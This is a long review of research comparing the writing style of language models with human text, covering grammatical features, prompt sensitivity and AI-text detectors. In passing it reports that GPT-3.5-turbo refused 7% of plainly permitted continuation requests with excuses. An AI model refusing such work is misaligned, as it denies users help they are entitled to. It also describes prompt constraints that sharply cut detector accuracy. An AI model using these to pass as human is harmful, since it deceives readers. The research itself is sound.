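| Past tense | Less | Llama 8B and Gemma 12B in stories |

Other differences appeared in only one register. In conversation, all the models used more pied-piping, a construction in which a preposition comes before "which" or "whom", as in "the house in which we lived", where most people would say "the house we lived in". In academic writing the models split more infinitives, and in stories they used more past participial clauses. Nouns other than nominalizations were more common in the models' conversation, stories and instructions than in human text, but less common in their academic writing, so "models use more nouns" is not a safe general rule.

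Biber grouped features that tend to rise and fall together into dimensions. One dimension runs from involved language, with many contractions, questions and uses of "I" and "you", to informational language, with many nouns and long words. In conversation, all seven models used less involved language than the human speakers. The human transcripts record real speech, with its hesitations and unfinished sentences, whereas a model writing a conversation may produce something more like the dialogue in a play. Many people would probably do the same if they had to write one. Part of the very large gap may therefore come from comparing speech with writing.

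The models' texts also varied less than the human texts in four of the five registers, although Apertus 70B and Llama 8B matched the human spread in academic writing. In conversation, the models' texts varied more. The MMD reflects these differences in spread, which a comparison of average rates would not show.

### Adding example texts

Before changing the wording of any prompt, Nieth and colleagues made a larger change by giving the models one, two or three human texts from the same register. These examples came from a separate set, so they never included the texts that the models' output was compared with. Each example followed the words "Certainly, here is my answer:", as if the model had written it in reply to an earlier request.

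The examples often brought the models' text closer to human text, but usually only a little. The main exception was Llama 8B, whose stories and news were relatively far from human text without examples and much closer with them. More examples did not always help. In conversation, Llama 8B was closer to human text with one example than with two or three.

Even with three examples, no model came within the human baseline in any of the five registers. A human news article contains much more information about how journalists write than a politer or more formal request does. If three examples do not close the gap, a small change in wording probably won't either, although it could change the size of the gap.

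### Four more ways to ask for a conversation

Nieth and colleagues tested prompt stability with their four extra templates, which vary order, tone and phrasing. They used these templates only for conversation and included no example texts. Each of the seven models generated 600 texts per template, adding 16,800 conversations to those from the original prompt.

The paper prints one of the four templates. Here it is beside the original.

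| Part of the prompt | Original | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "You are tasked with writing a conversation between 2 or more people" | "Your task is to write a multi-speaker conversation" |
| Length | "Write a conversation of at least 400 words" | "The conversation should be at least 400 words long" |
| Ending and topics | "You do not need to finish the conversation or cover all topics mentioned" | No instruction |
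| Beginning | "You can start with an already ongoing conversation" | "It may begin in the middle of an interaction" |
| Speaker labels | "Please indicate each speaker with" numbered labels | "Label turns as", then the same labels |
| User request | "Please write a conversation given the following context" | "Generate a conversation using the following information" |
| Opening words of the answer | "Certainly, here is my answer:" | "Sure, here is my answer:" |

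The two templates are very similar. Both supply the same details about the speakers and the setting, require at least 400 words, let the conversation start in the middle and number the speakers in the same way. Both put a short, agreeable phrase at the start of the model's answer. The alternative omits the two uses of "please", which makes it slightly brisker, but neither is casual, rude or especially formal. Their shared instructions come in the same order, so any reordering must be in the other three templates.

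As well as changing the wording, the alternative leaves out the original's sentence telling the model that it need not finish the conversation or cover every topic. Without it, a model might hurry through all the topics and end the conversation neatly, which real speakers rarely do. If this template's distance differs from the original's, the missing sentence could be the reason.

The similarities between the two templates also limit the test. Both ask for a "conversation" without mentioning that the human texts are transcripts of recorded speech. A prompt that asked for a transcript, with hesitations and interruptions, might shift the style much more than replacing "Certainly" with "Sure", but it would also add a constraint and so test more than rewording. Neither template gives the model a role, whereas the system prompts for news, academic writing and instructions cast it as a newspaper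 writer, an author of conference papers and an author of wikiHow articles, respectively. The stability test doesn't show how much those roles contribute.

### What changed and what stayed the same

The wording of the prompt affected the distances. For each model, Nieth and colleagues plot the average over the five templates together with the smallest and largest values, and the values differ. The exact distance a researcher reports between a model and human conversation therefore depends partly on the template.

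The models, however, stayed in the same order of closeness to human conversation under every template. For each pair of templates, Nieth and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the seven models' distances under one and their distances under the other. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of distances, plotted against each other, fall exactly on a straight line. The lowest correlation was 0.985, although a value this high is possible even if one template doubles every distance. No model reached the human baseline under any template.

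Smaller models' results seemed to shift more than larger models' when the prompt wording changed. This pattern is tentative because the test covered only seven models from four families, but it fits how Llama 8B responded to example texts. Researchers who test small models therefore have a particular reason to try more than one prompt.

Some of each model's variation across templates must be chance. Nieth and colleagues do not report a second run of the original template, so their results cannot show how much comes from the wording. With 600 conversations per template, chance probably accounts for a small part of the variation.

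The templates vary order, tone and phrasing together, so the test also does not show which of them mattered. If one increased the distance and another decreased it, the effects could partly cancel out, making the results look more stable than if each property were varied separately.

Stability is also easy to find in conversation, because the models were so far from people there that a new template would have had to reduce the distance enormously to bring any of them within the baseline. The gap was much smaller in wikiHow articles, so the same amount of movement would be a larger share of it. The paper's conclusion describes its results as stable across prompt variations, not just for conversation, but the results for each of the other four registers come from a single wording, apart from the added examples.

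Individual features can change a lot even when the overall distance is stable. In the earlier case, a more relaxed prompt cut the excess of nominalizations in news from 10 per 1,000 words to 2. With a standard deviation of 8, the gap shrinks from 1.25 standard deviations to 0.25. As a rough estimate, if the 67 features are independent and normally distributed and the bandwidth is 11.6, the gap's contribution to the squared MMD falls from about 0.007 to about 0.0003. A finding about nominalizations would almost disappear, but small shifts in the other 66 features could easily hide the change in the squared MMD.

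Nieth and colleagues report comparisons of individual features only for the original templates. Their finding that models use more nominalizations and present participial clauses is well supported across registers and models, but they have not shown that it holds when the prompt changes. They themselves call for a more in-depth analysis of prompt sensitivity.

Much of the material for such a test is already public: the code, templates and human samples, along with the averages, standard deviations and bandwidth for each register. Another researcher could write new templates for wikiHow articles, generate 600 texts from each, and measure them on the same scale as the original results. They could also count the features separately for each template without generating any more texts.

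## The view that the differences belong to the model

On this view, instruction-tuned models show the same stylistic tendencies in almost any writing task. The wording of a prompt can strengthen or weaken these tendencies, but it doesn't create them. Nieth and colleagues ranked seven models by how close their output was to human conversation and found the same order under five prompt templates. This fits the view, but the two templates they print are very similar. Studies whose prompts have little in common provide better evidence.

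### A prompt that asks for the human style

Reinhart and colleagues gave their models human writing to imitate. They collected 12,000 human texts in six categories: academic writing, news, fiction, speech (such as podcast transcripts), blogs, and film and television scripts. They gave the instruction-tuned models about 500 words of a text and asked them to continue it in the "same style, tone, and diction". After dropping every text for which any model refused or wrote too little, they had 8,290 human texts, each with continuations from GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and four versions of Llama 3.

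The instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses at 2 to 5 times the human rate and nominalizations at about 1.5 to 2 times. GPT-4o differed most clearly on these features:

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate as a multiple of the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clauses | "leaning on his agility" | 5.3 |
| Relative clauses with "that" as subject | "the dog that bit me" | 2.6 |
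| Nominalizations | "robustness" | 2.1 |
| Phrasal coordination | "salt and pepper" | 1.9 |
| Passives that don't name who acted | "the window was broken" | about 0.5 |

A model continuing a podcast was given 500 words of casual speech and told to match them, so the prompt should have narrowed the gap if it had any effect. This makes the prompt a weaker explanation for formal prose here than it would be if it had simply requested an article.

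Reinhart and colleagues also trained a classifier on Biber features alone to identify which of the six models, or a person, had written a text. It was correct 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Most of its mistakes confused two sizes of the same model, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, and it misclassified only 4.2% of the model texts as human.

Classifiers trained to distinguish one model's text from human text were usually 93–98% accurate, even on a second collection of texts, but both collections used the same prompt. Accuracy fell sharply on abstracts that GPT-3.5 had written from only a paper's title. Classifiers trained on instruction-tuned models still did better than chance, but those trained on base models did not. The prompt, the model and the kind of text all changed at once, so it's impossible to say which caused the drop.

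### A prompt that says nothing about style

Rallapalli, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Stylistic Variation in Human and LLM Writing*, counted the same Biber features in RAID, a dataset that Dugan and colleagues released in 2024 for testing detectors. RAID starts from 13,371 human documents in eight genres: abstracts, books, news, poetry, recipes, Reddit posts, reviews and Wikipedia articles. Eleven models wrote their own versions of each document, under up to four settings for choosing the next word. Rallapalli and colleagues excluded the versions that RAID's creators had altered to fool detectors, leaving 467,985 texts, made up of the human documents and 34 model versions of each.

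The prompts are very short. The prompt for an abstract was "Write the abstract for the academic paper titled", followed by the title. That title was the only human text the chat models received.

| | Reinhart and colleagues | Rallapalli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Human text in the prompt | About 500 words | A title |
| Instruction about style | Match the text | None |
| Length requested | 500 words | None |
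| Instruction-tuned models | GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, two versions of Llama 3 | Earlier ones, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2 |

Across all the models, the five most overused features were relative clauses with "that" as subject, contractions, past participial clauses ("the solution produced by this process"), nominalizations, and sentence relatives, which comment on a whole statement ("Bob likes fried mangoes, which is disgusting"). Rallapalli and colleagues conclude that the main characteristics of model text are robust to prompt settings. They add that the overuse is more pronounced in the chat models, as Reinhart and colleagues had found for instruction-tuned models.

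The two sets of results agree less closely than this conclusion suggests. Reinhart and colleagues single out four features that were much more common in text from all their instruction-tuned models than in human text: present participial clauses, relative clauses with "that" as subject, nominalizations and phrasal coordination. Only the relative clauses and nominalizations are in Rallapalli and colleagues' top five. The other two may still be more common in model text than in human text, but by a smaller multiple.

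Contractions are typical of conversation, so they are harder to reconcile with a dense, noun-heavy style. Findings on downtoners such as "barely" also conflict. Every model in RAID, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, used fewer of them than people did, but in the study by Reinhart and colleagues, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini used more than people did. OpenAI's models may have changed between versions, or the prompt may have caused the difference.

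The overuse of nominalizations is the best-supported difference, and the evidence for it is fairly strong. Models overused them when they continued a human text, when they had only a title, and, in the study by Nieth and colleagues, when they had a description of the situation. Present participial clauses were clearly more common in model text in two of these three studies. The evidence does not establish the general claim that models have "the same style" whatever the prompt.

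### How a habit can survive a change of genre

Rallapalli and colleagues also found that genre affected style more than the source of the text did. When they averaged the features for each combination of genre and source, poems were close to other poems and abstracts to other abstracts, whether a person or a model had written them. They conclude that models adapt their style to the genre.

This seems to contradict Reinhart's remark, which Johndrow quotes in *Is It Human, or Is It AI?*, that models "don't necessarily adapt to the writing style". But both can be right. Suppose people use 40 nominalizations per 1,000 words in abstracts and 10 in product reviews, while a model uses 60 and 15. The model has adapted a great deal, since its rate in abstracts is four times its rate in reviews, but in both genres it still uses 50% more than people do.

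A prompt can greatly change the style of a text without much changing how it differs from human text. A change in the gap between model and human texts of the same genre would therefore count against this view, but evidence that models write differently when asked for a poem does not.

### Why unlike prompts count for more than paraphrases

Suppose a researcher has a model write news articles of at least 400 words, each from a one-sentence summary, and finds too many nominalizations in them. A critic suggests that the minimum length causes this, because a model given so little information may pad its article with abstract nouns. The researcher tries a politer prompt, a more casual one, and one with the instructions reordered. The excess appears every time.

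This doesn't answer the critic. All the prompt variants keep the minimum length and the short summary, so the excess of nominalizations would recur even if padding were the whole cause. A prompt with no minimum length would be a much better test, and so would one that supplies 500 words of material to build on. If nominalizations are still too common under both, padding is no longer a good explanation.

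Some invented probabilities show how much difference this makes. Suppose the researcher at first considers two explanations equally likely: the excess is a habit of the model, or something in the original prompt caused it. If it is a habit of the model, it has a 95% chance of recurring under any new prompt. If the original prompt caused it, it has a 90% chance of recurring under a paraphrase, which probably contains the same cause, but only a 30% chance under a very different prompt.

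| New prompt | Chance of recurring if the model is the cause | Chance of recurring if the original prompt is the cause | Probability that the model is the cause, once the excess recurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Very different prompt | 95% | 30% | 76% |

Adding more paraphrases helps less than it might seem to. If the first one kept the cause, the next nine probably did too.

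When results disagree, the cause is easier to find if the prompts are paraphrases of each other, because fewer things have changed. RAID's excess of contractions could come from its prompts, its older models or its mix of genres, and comparing the two studies can't show which. A test that changed only the wording could separate the effect of the prompts from the other two.

A more basic weakness of the comparison is that Rallapalli and colleagues did not vary the prompt within their own experiment. Each of their models received one form of prompt per genre, and their claims about prompts rest on comparing their results with those of Reinhart and colleagues. The two studies used different human texts and had no model version in common. The agreement between them therefore suggests that instruction-tuned models in general overuse nominalizations, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o, for example,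 would overuse them to the same degree if prompted with only a title.

The two studies are also not fully independent. Both used the same software to count features, and the statistician Ronald Yurko worked on both. A fault in the software would affect both human and model texts, but perhaps not equally, because human texts contain more typing errors and unfinished sentences.

### Do detectors recognise text from a new prompt?

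If a model keeps its habits under every prompt, a detector trained on its responses to one prompt should recognise its responses to another. Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) tested this in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, using 12,000 human texts divided equally between abstracts, news, product reviews and answers to questions. Seven models wrote a counterpart to each text under each of six kinds of prompt, which produced 504,000 model texts.

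The simplest prompt gave only details such as the title and length. Another included three human texts as examples, and a third asked the model to imitate the style of one human text. Two more encouraged the model to work step by step. The last had the model criticise its own draft and rewrite it up to three times to sound more human. Xia and colleagues removed giveaways such as "Certainly!" and then trained a separate detector for each combination of prompt, model and kind of text.

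The detectors were almost perfect on new texts from the prompt they had been trained on, and most changes of prompt made little difference. But accuracy fell to 80–89% with the prompt that included three human examples, whether the detectors were trained or tested on those texts. Accuracy could fall much further when the kind of text changed, to as low as 57% for detectors trained on abstracts and tested on news. Detectors trained on text from Qwen or Solar also did poorly on text from Llama.

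These results support the view that the differences belong to the model, but they reveal little about any particular feature. A detector only has to classify each text as human or model-written. If a new prompt cut a model's excess of nominalizations in half, the detector might still classify every text correctly. The detectors were also neural networks that took the whole text as input, so they may have relied on cues that have nothing to do with grammar.

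Xia and colleagues tried to find out which features explained the successes and failures. For each of 80 features, they subtracted the gap between human and model text in the test set from the gap in the training set, then correlated this shift with the detector's accuracy. Across all models and kinds of text, the strongest correlation was about 0.11 or 0.12 when the prompt changed, depending on the type of detector. When the model changed, it was 0.42, for the share of past-tense verbs. The strongest feature therefore accounts for about 1% of the variation in accuracy when the prompt changes and 17% when the model changes (the squares of the correlations).

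This calculation can't show that prompts hardly affect style. Suppose the gap in nominalizations is 5 per 1,000 words larger under prompt A than under prompt B. The shift is +5 for a detector trained on A and tested on B, and −5 for one trained on B and tested on A. If both detectors do equally badly, the two cases cancel out and the correlation is zero, however much the style changed. The method picks up a feature only when detectors transfer better in one direction than in the other.

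The correlations were much higher in some settings. For reviews by Llama 70B, the number of short sentences had a correlation above 0.7 with detection accuracy across prompts. With only 36 accuracy scores and 80 features per setting, the best correlation could easily reach 0.4 by chance, but 0.7 is less likely to be a coincidence. Prompts seem to have changed sentence length in these reviews in a way that affected detection.

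### A pilot test of model family against prompt

*A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler detector that bases its decisions on 284 measurable linguistic features. The main experiments cover 30 models and ten kinds of text but only one kind of prompt, in which the model continues the first 30 words of a human text. An appendix describes a small pilot with a second kind of prompt.

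The pilot uses text from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. In one dataset, models continued human comments, and in the other, GPT, LLaMA and Mistral models replied directly to posts. El Attar and colleagues trained a detector on one dataset and tested it on the other, first with all the models and then with only the OpenAI and LLaMA families in both datasets. The scores are F1 out of 100, averaged over human and model texts.

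| Trained on | Tested on | All models | Families matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct replies | Continuations | 76.9 | 87.3 |
| Continuations | Direct replies | 45.3 | 84.9 |

Matching the families improved the score in both directions, and El Attar and colleagues conclude that the match between models has a large effect while the prompt appears to have a smaller one. The second row clearly supports this. The first row is less clear, because there changing the prompt lowered the score about as much as changing the models did. A detector trained and tested on direct replies scored 98.8. Switching to continuations lowered that by 11.5 points even with matched families, and adding the other families lowered it by another 10.4.

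A lack of relevant examples can't fully explain the very low score of 45.3, because that detector had learned from all 30 models, including the OpenAI and LLaMA families. It identified only 26% of the models' direct replies as machine-written, against 90% for the detector trained on those two families alone. The other families include some very small, old models with their own weaknesses, and the detector may have learned to recognize those. The gap between the detectors shows that the choice of models matters a great deal, but it doesn't measure the effect of the prompt. The human comments also came from different datasets, so the prompt was never the only thing that changed.

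### Telling models apart on prompts the classifier has not seen

A related test is whether a classifier can identify which model wrote a text. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) gave 799 open-ended prompts to eight models, each from a different family, including Llama 4 Maverick, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1. On prompts excluded from its training data, their classifier identified the right model 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Using only vocabulary and grammar statistics, it was right 61% of the time.

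They then turned each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning and, to some extent, its style, and subtracted the average embedding of all eight models' responses to the same prompt. This removed most of the prompt's shared effect on the responses, and accuracy in identifying the model rose from 66% to 84%. If the differences between models came mainly from the prompt, removing that effect should not have made the models easier to tell apart.

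The differences don't depend on detailed instructions either. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports systematic differences between models even under minimal prompts that set no topic. But Modarres and colleagues found that classifiers transferred much less well to highly constrained writing tasks, which leave less room for a model's usual patterns.

Neither paper compares the models with people. A model's style could be easy to recognise and still fall within the range of human writing, as a novelist's can. The results show that models have lasting styles, which the view requires, but they don't show that those styles differ from human writing in the same way under every prompt.

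### Base models received different prompts

Supporters of this view can also attribute the habits to instruction tuning. A base version of Llama 3 and its instruction-tuned version share the same original training, so a difference in their style seems to come from the instruction tuning. Reinhart and colleagues found the base versions much closer to human rates. Similarly, Rallapalli and colleagues found that human text in RAID often fell into the same group as text from base models.

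In both studies, however, the base models received a different form of prompt from the other models. Reinhart and colleagues gave the base models only the human text and added an instruction for the others. In RAID, chat models were told to write an abstract, whereas base models continued from a heading that began "The following is the full text of the abstract".

| | Bare text or heading to continue | Instruction |
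|---|---|---|
| Base model | Tested in both studies | Not tested |
| Instruction-tuned model | Not tested | Tested in both studies |

Suppose a base model uses 22 nominalizations per 1,000 words when it continues a bare text, and its instruction-tuned version uses 36 when it follows an instruction. These figures can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the prompt, because both changed. Giving the instruction-tuned model the bare text would separate them. If it then uses 34, the tuning explains nearly all of the difference, and if it uses 24, most of the difference comes from the instruction.

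The problem may be less serious for Reinhart and colleagues, who instructed the tuned models to match the human style. That should have made the models' text more like human text, so the real effect of tuning could be larger than measured. But any instruction might also lead a model to write in the style it learned for answering requests. RAID's prompts don't include an instruction to match the human style, so there is no similar reason to think its measured differences are too small.

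This confounding affects only the claim about instruction tuning. The finding that instruction-tuned models overuse nominalizations comes from comparing them directly with people, so it doesn't depend on the base models.

### Evidence from newer models

The models in RAID run from GPT-2, released in 2019, to GPT-4, released in 2023, and the models Reinhart and colleagues studied date from 2024. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of Biber features in human text and in text generated under several prompts by the leading models of late 2025 or 2026.

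The closest test is in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026). Gupta and Ishihara asked six models to imitate 100 Amazon reviewers. Each time, the model saw three reviews by one person and wrote a new one about a different type of product. They used a simple prompt with minimal instructions and a complex prompt that added guidance on style and told the model not to copy. They then used a neural network trained to recognise authors to measure how far each new review was from the person's own.

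| Model | Distance, simple prompt | Distance, complex prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.305 | 0.296 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.385 | 0.370 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.448 | 0.450 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.466 | 0.451 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.487 | 0.480 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.447 | 0.532 |

For comparison, two reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.371 apart. Under both prompts, text from the GPT, DeepSeek and Grok models was therefore further from the imitated person's writing than a randomly chosen reviewer's would typically be. This is hard to attribute to the prompt wording, since both prompts asked for that person's style.

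The prompt hardly mattered for five of the models, which ranked in the same order under the simple and complex prompts. Grok went from third closest to the human reviews under the simple prompt to last under the complex one. It also copied far less under the complex prompt, with 2 sentences taken word for word instead of 38, which could explain part of the change. But GPT-5.2 Pro also copied less and did not move away from the human reviews. Copying also makes Gemini's lead misleading, since it reused 743 sentences exactly under the simple prompt, compared with 58 exact matches between people's own reviews.

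The complex prompt adds constraints, so this doesn't test rewording alone. The distance also reflects whatever the neural network has learned to detect about an author, and nobody can work out the rate of nominalizations from it.

In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) used features that are easier to interpret. They compared human texts with texts from eight open models in five kinds of writing. Lexical diversity, the variety of words in a text, was among the five most useful features for detection in 13 of 14 comparisons. The same method was right 82% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 79% for GPT-5.4 mini, compared with more than 90% for seven of the eight open models.

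A feature can help detect model text in every study even if the direction of the difference varies. Shan and colleagues found lexical diversity about two standard deviations higher in model text. Rallapalli and colleagues found almost the same average in both, although the human texts varied less. Most of the studies that Terčon and Dobrovoljc surveyed point to a smaller vocabulary in model text. Text length affects these measures, and the models differ in age, so the disagreement may have nothing to do with prompts. Still, with results this inconsistent, lexical diversity is a poor candidate for a fixed habit of models in general.

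Shan and colleagues did not vary the prompts for writing from scratch, but they had three of the models edit human texts with 31 different prompts. Editing raised lexical diversity only slightly. It lowered entropy, a measure of how evenly a text uses its different words, whereas text written from scratch had higher entropy than human text. The small rise in diversity is to be expected when a person has supplied most of the words, but the drop in entropy suggests that the direction of the entropy difference depends on the task.

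Other habits do seem to persist when models only edit text. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that models asked for minimal edits to essays still increased adjectives by 40–87% and cut pronouns by 31–56%. People revising essays usually changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. The models' changes fit the dense, impersonal style that other researchers find in text models write from scratch. But Shan and colleagues found that editing lowered the share of content words, which include adjectives and nouns, so the two studies' findings conflict on whether edited text becomes denser.

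## The view that the differences belong to the prompt

An instruction-tuned model can write a nursery rhyme or a legal notice on request, so it has no single style that appears in everything it writes. Researchers measure the style it uses in response to their usual kind of prompt, which is a short, polite instruction, often with a sentence about the role it should play. According to this view, a finding such as "the model uses too many nominalizations" is often a finding about that kind of prompt. Most studies use one prompt, and researchers tend to write similar ones, so the same result can recur across studies without being a fixed property of the model.

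El Attar and colleagues warn that some reported signs of model text may come from prompts or other settings. They therefore used only continuation prompts, which makes their 30 models easier to compare but limits the results to one kind of prompt.

Supporters of this view can also answer the evidence from dissimilar prompts. Reinhart and colleagues supplied 500 words to continue and RAID's creators supplied only a title, but the chat models received an instruction in both cases. If the role of an assistant produces the dense, noun-heavy style, replacing one instruction with another will not remove the cause. A better test would change the description of the assistant or drop the instruction altogether, and Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) did both in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*.

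### Comparing a continuation with the author's own

Milička and colleagues started from BE21, a collection of 500 samples of recent British English in many genres. They gave a model the first 500 words of each sample to continue, then compared the continuation with the rest of the human text, about 1,500 words. They tested 16 models released between 2023 and early 2025. Thirteen were chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and three simply continued the text they received. They repeated the test in Czech with 676 samples.

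Instead of reporting 67 features separately, they scored each text on Biber's six dimensions. A person's style also drifts over the course of a text. In BE21, the second parts scored on average 1.5 points lower than the first on the dimension from informational to involved language. Milička and colleagues therefore scaled each model's shift by the variation between the two human parts:

*b* = average of (human second part − model continuation) ÷ standard error of (human second part − human first part)

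The standard error is the uncertainty in an average, or the standard deviation divided by √*n* for *n* texts. Suppose the two human parts differ with a standard deviation of 9 points. With 500 texts, the standard error is about 0.4, so a model whose continuations average 6 points below the human ones gets a *b* of 15. To rank the models, Milička and colleagues combined the six values into one distance:

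*B* = √(*b*₁² + *b*₂² + … + *b*₆²)

The standard error shrinks as the sample grows, so the same 6-point shift would give a *b* of 30 with 2,000 texts. A high score means the model clearly differs from people, but it doesn't measure the size of the difference.

Most models shifted the text in the same directions. Their continuations were more informational, less abstract, and more explicit about what they referred to than the human ones. The models matched the human texts' degree of narrative much better than they matched these other features. These shared tendencies fit the view that the differences come from the model, but 12 of the 13 chat models were tested with only one system prompt.

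### GPT-3.5 under two system prompts

That short system prompt asked for at least 5,000 words in the same manner and style. Without it, the chat models tended to summarise the text or answer questions in it instead of continuing it.

For one model, GPT-3.5-turbo, Milička and colleagues produced a second set of texts under the long system prompt that OpenAI used for ChatGPT in November 2023, which begins "You are ChatGPT". This prompt shifted the text a long way, by a similar amount in every genre. When they grouped the models by score, GPT-3.5-turbo with the long prompt was grouped with GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o rather than with GPT-3.5-turbo under the short prompt. It also fell in the English ranking, to a place among the models least like people.

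This is the best single piece of evidence for the view. A researcher would have found a clear difference between GPT-3.5-turbo's writing and that of its successors using only the short prompt, but little difference using only the long one.

However, the grouping is weak evidence for this conclusion, because changing only the temperature moved at least one model to a different group. GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo were in the same group at temperature 1 but in different main groups at temperature 0. The large shift in the scores is better evidence.

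The two prompts also differed in where they placed the request to continue the human text. The short prompt put it before the text. ChatGPT's system prompt doesn't ask for a continuation, so Milička and colleagues added a brief instruction after the text. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) reports that they first tried putting this instruction before the text, but GPT-3.5-turbo often refused and wrote only about half as much as they wanted.

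Moving one instruction therefore strongly affected whether the model did the task at all. The move and the wording of the instruction may also have affected the style. If the instruction didn't repeat the request to match the human style, the comparison also includes the loss of that constraint. Separating these causes would take at least one more set of texts, with the short system prompt and the instruction at the end.

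GPT-3.5-turbo refused 7.0% of the time under the long prompt, even with the instruction at the end, and 0.0% of the time under the short one at the same temperature. Many of its texts had fewer than 100 words, often because it gave a creative excuse for not continuing. Refusals probably don't explain the shift in style. To move an average by 3 points, 7% of the texts would have to differ from the rest by more than 40 points, and the shift would then come from a few extreme texts instead of appearing evenly across genres.

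In Czech, GPT-3.5-turbo with the long prompt again resembled GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, but this time the short-prompt version was in the same larger group. The long-prompt version also ranked in the best quarter of the models, although its system prompt was in English, so the long prompt doesn't always put a model at the bottom of the ranking. Milička and colleagues gave Claude and Gemini only the short prompt, so this experiment can't show whether they would have shifted as much as GPT-3.5-turbo.

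### Text with no instruction at all

The three models that continued bare text received no system prompt. One of them, the base version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, had the best overall score in English. Its text was about as far from the human second parts as the two human parts were from each other. OpenAI's davinci-002, an older base model, also did very well, especially on explicitness, where almost every chat model shifted strongly.

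These results agree with what Reinhart and colleagues found for smaller base models, but both the training and the prompt differ here too. The third model, a version of GPT-3.5-turbo, is more informative because OpenAI had tuned it to follow instructions but it accepts bare text, a combination missing from the earlier studies. At temperature 1, its output was very close to human text, so tuning evidently hadn't removed the ability to write in a range of human styles.

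Compared with this version, the chat version shifted mainly in fiction, including humour, mystery and romance. Its news and academic writing stayed about the same. This makes sense if an instruction pulls the text towards informational prose, because news and academic writing are already close to it.

At temperature 0, however, the version that continued bare text came second to last in the English ranking. OpenAI also released the two versions separately, and their training may have differed. The comparison supports the view that the instruction matters, but it doesn't isolate the instruction's effect.

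That drop was unusual. For most models, Milička and colleagues found no systematic effect of temperature on the six dimensions, and texts from the same model at temperatures 0 and 1 usually fell into the same group. Individual features can still change with temperature. Lexical diversity was at least as high at temperature 1 as at 0 for every model except DeepSeek in Czech.

The phrase "a testament to the" is harder to attribute to the prompt. It occurs 163 times per million words in the English model texts and never in BE21. It is common in instruction-tuned models from several companies and rare or absent in the base models, and nothing in the short prompt suggests it. Milička and colleagues think it may have spread because developers train models on text from other models. A prompt could still make such a phrase more or less likely, but it doesn't explain why unrelated models share it.

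### Resampling, paraphrasing and adding a constraint

Milička and colleagues changed several things at once. An older experiment separates chance, wording and a change in the request. Koike, Kaneko and Okazaki (2023), in *How You Prompt Matters!*, asked GPT-3.5-turbo (ChatGPT) and GPT-4 to write 500 essays each on questions that American school pupils had also answered. The original prompt asked for an essay on the question at the same length as the pupil's. They then measured how well detectors could tell the essays apart, using three ways of producing 12 sets of essays:

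| Method | What changed between the 12 sets |
|---|---|
| Resampling | Nothing, so any variation is chance |
| Paraphrasing | The wording of the request |
| Adding a constraint | One set had the original prompt, and the other 11 each had an extra sentence about the quality of the essay |

The result for each set was an F1 score, which combines recall, the share of model essays that the detector catches, with precision, the share of its accusations that are correct:

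F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a detector identifies 300 of 500 model essays and wrongly flags 100 essays by pupils. Its recall is 60%, its precision is 75%, and its F1 is 67 out of 100. Koike and colleagues used the same human essays every time, so a lower score means the detector missed more of the model essays. For each method, they calculated the standard deviation of the 12 scores.

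They used three detectors. Other researchers had trained the HC3 detector on answers to questions and the ArguGPT detector on argumentative essays. The third was ChatGPT itself, which judged each essay after seeing five human and five model examples. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation, recalculated from the published scores without the two constraints that had the largest effect.

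| Essays by | Detector | Resampling | Paraphrasing | Adding a constraint | Without the top two constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | HC3 | 1.02 | 4.07 | 12.76 | 2.9 |
| ChatGPT | ArguGPT | 0.30 | 0.84 | 6.69 | 0.7 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT with examples | 0.48 | 0.58 | 1.15 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4 | HC3 | 1.09 | 3.42 | 4.13 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4 | ArguGPT | 1.14 | 2.43 | 14.38 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT with examples | 0.68 | 0.69 | 1.26 | 1.2 |

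With the HC3 and ArguGPT detectors, paraphrasing moved the scores two to four times as much as chance did. The paraphrasing figures include a little chance variation. Removing it lowers the figure for ChatGPT's essays and the HC3 detector from 4.07 to √(4.07² − 1.02²), or about 3.9. When ChatGPT judged GPT-4's essays, paraphrasing had no visible effect beyond chance.

The two constraints with the largest effect were to use "a professional-level vocabulary" and to use "diverse word choices and sentence structures". The vocabulary constraint cut the HC3 detector's score on ChatGPT's essays from 78.2 to 37.9, and the variety constraint cut it to 56.8. On GPT-4's essays, the same constraints cut the ArguGPT detector's score from 84.0 to 40.9 and 50.9, respectively.

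The GPT-4 results are less consistent. With the HC3 detector, constraints caused only slightly more variation than paraphrasing did. But this detector scored 12.3 on GPT-4's essays with the original prompt, so it was already missing most of them and its score could not fall much further. The request for professional vocabulary reduced the score to 0.7.

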